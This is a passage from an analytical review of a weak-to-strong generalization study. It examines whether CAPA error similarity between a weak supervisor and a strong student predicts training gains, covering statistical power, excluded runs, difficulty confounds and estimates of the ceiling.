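The paper gives a p-value below 0.01 for the adjusted correlation. A correlation of −0.35 needs about 55 independent runs to reach that level. The paper has 180 runs but only 15 datasets, and similarity hardly varies between pairs on the same dataset, so the number of independent results is probably much closer to 15. With 15, an adjusted correlation would have to reach about 0.53 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level.

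With 15 independent results, the unadjusted correlation of −0.85 would still be highly significant, with a 95% interval of about −0.60 to −0.95. The same calculation for the adjusted correlation gives −0.74 to +0.22, which includes zero. Only the unadjusted correlation is statistically solid, and the accuracy gap may explain it.

The team also left out some runs after seeing the results. They tried three more supervisors (SmolLM 1.7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B) but dropped them because weak-to-strong training made students worse on some tasks. Those supervisors were less accurate than the students were at the start. The team also dropped HellaSwag, a commonsense dataset on which both models often scored below 60%. The paper discloses these exclusions, and there are reasonable grounds for each. But a forecast would be most valuable where training might do harm, as it did for some of OpenAI's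 chess students with very weak supervisors, and those cases are missing.

### Hard questions can look like shared mistakes

CAPA compares two models with an imaginary pair whose mistakes fall on random questions. Real questions vary in difficulty, so two otherwise unrelated models will both tend to fail on the hard ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) lists this among the limitations of such scores.

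The effect can be large. Suppose half the questions in a dataset are so easy that both models always get them right, and the other half are so hard that both guess independently. Each model scores 75%. They agree on all the easy questions and half the hard ones, or 75% of the total, while chance agreement is 62.5%. CAPA is then $0.125/0.375 = 0.33$, near the top of the range in the experiment, although neither model has learned anything from the other and they share no misconceptions.

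This could be why similarity depends mostly on the task. A dataset that mixes trivial and nearly impossible questions would give high similarity scores for any pair of models. It would also leave little to gain, because the weak labels on the hard questions are random guesses. Low similarity would then suggest that the supervisor's mistakes fall on questions that are not hard for everyone, so they would look nearly random to the student. If so, CAPA partly measures error structure, and researchers can calculate it before training.

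CAPA before training is an incomplete measure of error structure because it compares the supervisor's mistakes with those the student makes at the start, not with those the student could learn. A supervisor that always answers long prompts incorrectly might have a low CAPA with a student that has never used prompt length to answer, but the student could easily learn to make the same mistakes in training.

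Accuracy also distorts comparisons between tasks. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models each agent's answers with a hidden normal variable and shows that equal CAPA values can correspond to very different underlying correlations. With a hidden correlation of 0.5, its formula gives a CAPA of 0.33 for two models that are 50% accurate, 0.31 at 75% and 0.20 at 95%. So easy tasks get similarity scores that are too low. Easy tasks also leave little room for improvement, so this distortion probably weakened the correlation between similarity and gain slightly instead of creating it.

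### Elicited and complementary knowledge

Burns and colleagues describe weak-to-strong training as eliciting what the student already knows. *Great Models Think Alike* suggests that the student also learns new things from its supervisor. To separate these two effects, its team sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model got them right, then scored the trained student on each group. For this comparison, the ceiling model trained on the same half of the correct labels as the supervisor.

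If only the ceiling model is right, a correct answer from the student must come from the student itself. If only the supervisor is right, a correct answer suggests that the student learned something from the supervisor that correct labels alone did not bring out. The accuracies below are averages over the 12 pairs. I estimated the shares of questions from the average scores.

| Who is right | Approximate share of questions | Trained student's accuracy |
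|---|---|---|
| Both | 76% | 97% |
| Only the ceiling model | 10% | 71.9% |
| Only the supervisor | 3% | 42.2% |
| Neither | 11% | 12% |

The student recovers more of what it could know by itself than of what only its supervisor knows. The groups also differ a lot in size. Multiplying share by accuracy, questions that only the ceiling model gets right contribute about 7 points to the student's score, and questions that only the supervisor gets right contribute about 1. (The estimated shares imply a total of about 84%, a little above the student's actual 82.5%, probably because averages over datasets don't multiply exactly.)

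When the supervisor and the ceiling disagree on a question with two possible answers, the student has to side with one of them. In these cases, it sided with the supervisor 42.2% of the time when the supervisor was right and 28.1% of the time when the supervisor was wrong. Much of the 42.2% could therefore come from imitation, so the 14-point difference is better evidence than the 42.2% alone that the student can tell when to follow its supervisor.

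On the weakly labelled training data, the student was right on 59% of the questions that only the supervisor got right and on 56% of those that only the ceiling got right, so the two kinds of knowledge contributed about equally. On new questions the student relied more on its own prior answers, which the team sees as the main room for improvement.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) gives some theoretical support for the idea. It analyses a simplified nonlinear setting in which the student learns easy, task-specific features from its supervisor and relies on its own pretraining for hard features that the supervisor cannot capture. The student outperforms its supervisor because it combines the two.

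### Is the usual ceiling too low?

The team gets a higher estimate of the ceiling, 89.2% instead of 86.3%, by counting a question as solvable if either the supervisor or the ceiling model answers it correctly.

But any two models that disagree will look complementary by this standard. If two models guess randomly and independently on two-way questions, at least one will be right on 75% of them. The paper also reports that training the same model on a different random half of the correct labels changes about 11% of its answers. If this applies to the ceiling model, two equally accurate copies would each be right on about half of the questions where they differ. Combining them would raise the ceiling by 5 or 6 points, about twice the 2.9 points gained by adding the weak supervisor. So that gain doesn't show that the supervisor has learned anything special. A student could not reach the higher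 figure anyway, because it can't tell in advance which of the two models is right.

Students that beat the usual ceiling are better evidence that it can be too low. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a Qwen2.5-Math-7B student learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. On AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, it did better than the same student trained directly by reinforcement learning. That ceiling came from a different training method, though, so the result may have more to do with reinforcement learning than with complementary knowledge. A few students in the preference experiments also beat their ceilings, but mostly by a point or two.

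### Using similarity as a forecast

The paper says that similarity can predict gains before training, whereas misfit is available only afterwards. CAPA can be computed before training, but it requires some correct labels. The observed agreement can be measured without them, but the chance agreement depends on each model's accuracy. Only the two average accuracies are needed, so a few hundred trusted answers would be enough. With 200 answers, the estimated accuracy of a student that is 75% accurate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and an error of that size shifts CAPA by about 0.04. The same answers would also give the accuracy gap, which predicts the improvement over the starting score about as well as CAPA does. The paper's correlations describe the datasets the team already had. Nobody seems to have fitted the relationship on some datasets and used it to predict the gain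 on others, which would be easy to do.

The team says that proving a causal effect would require making a model less similar to its supervisor without harming its abilities, and that how to do this is an open problem. Changing the task changes the similarity, but it also changes question difficulty, the student's starting score and label quality, and controlling for one accuracy gap cannot separate all of these.

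If the effect is causal, it may get weaker as models improve. Among 130 models that the team compared on two hard benchmarks, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the same trend with a different measure, the rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong. These comparisons don't involve a weak supervisor and a much stronger student, so they don't directly show that weak-to-strong gains will shrink, but they suggest that complementary supervisors could become harder to find.

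Later papers mostly cite the gain result or examine the CAPA score, and none appears to repeat the experiment. Li and Cai cite the result as evidence that a supervisor's accuracy doesn't fully determine how useful it is, though their simulations don't test CAPA. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that CAPA counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, and compares it with a score for shared wrong answers on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. After correction for chance, the two scores rank pairs of models similarly, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.98. The choice of score therefore probably matters little when comparing pairs on one benchmark, though it could still matter when comparing tasks.

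The 15 datasets include neither reward modelling nor chess. Reward modelling would be easy to add, because picking the better of two answers is already a binary task. OpenAI measured a PGR of about 10% on reward modelling, so a high CAPA there would support the theory and a low one would count against it.

Similarity of mistakes is harder to interpret in chess, because the number of possible wrong moves affects chance agreement and many untrained models produce no usable moves. The Qwen3 students of Uzunoğlu and colleagues solved no puzzles before training and would probably have had a CAPA close to zero with their supervisor, yet they improved by 11 to 38 points. When an untrained student can't yet answer in the required form, its mistakes are almost no help in predicting what it could learn.
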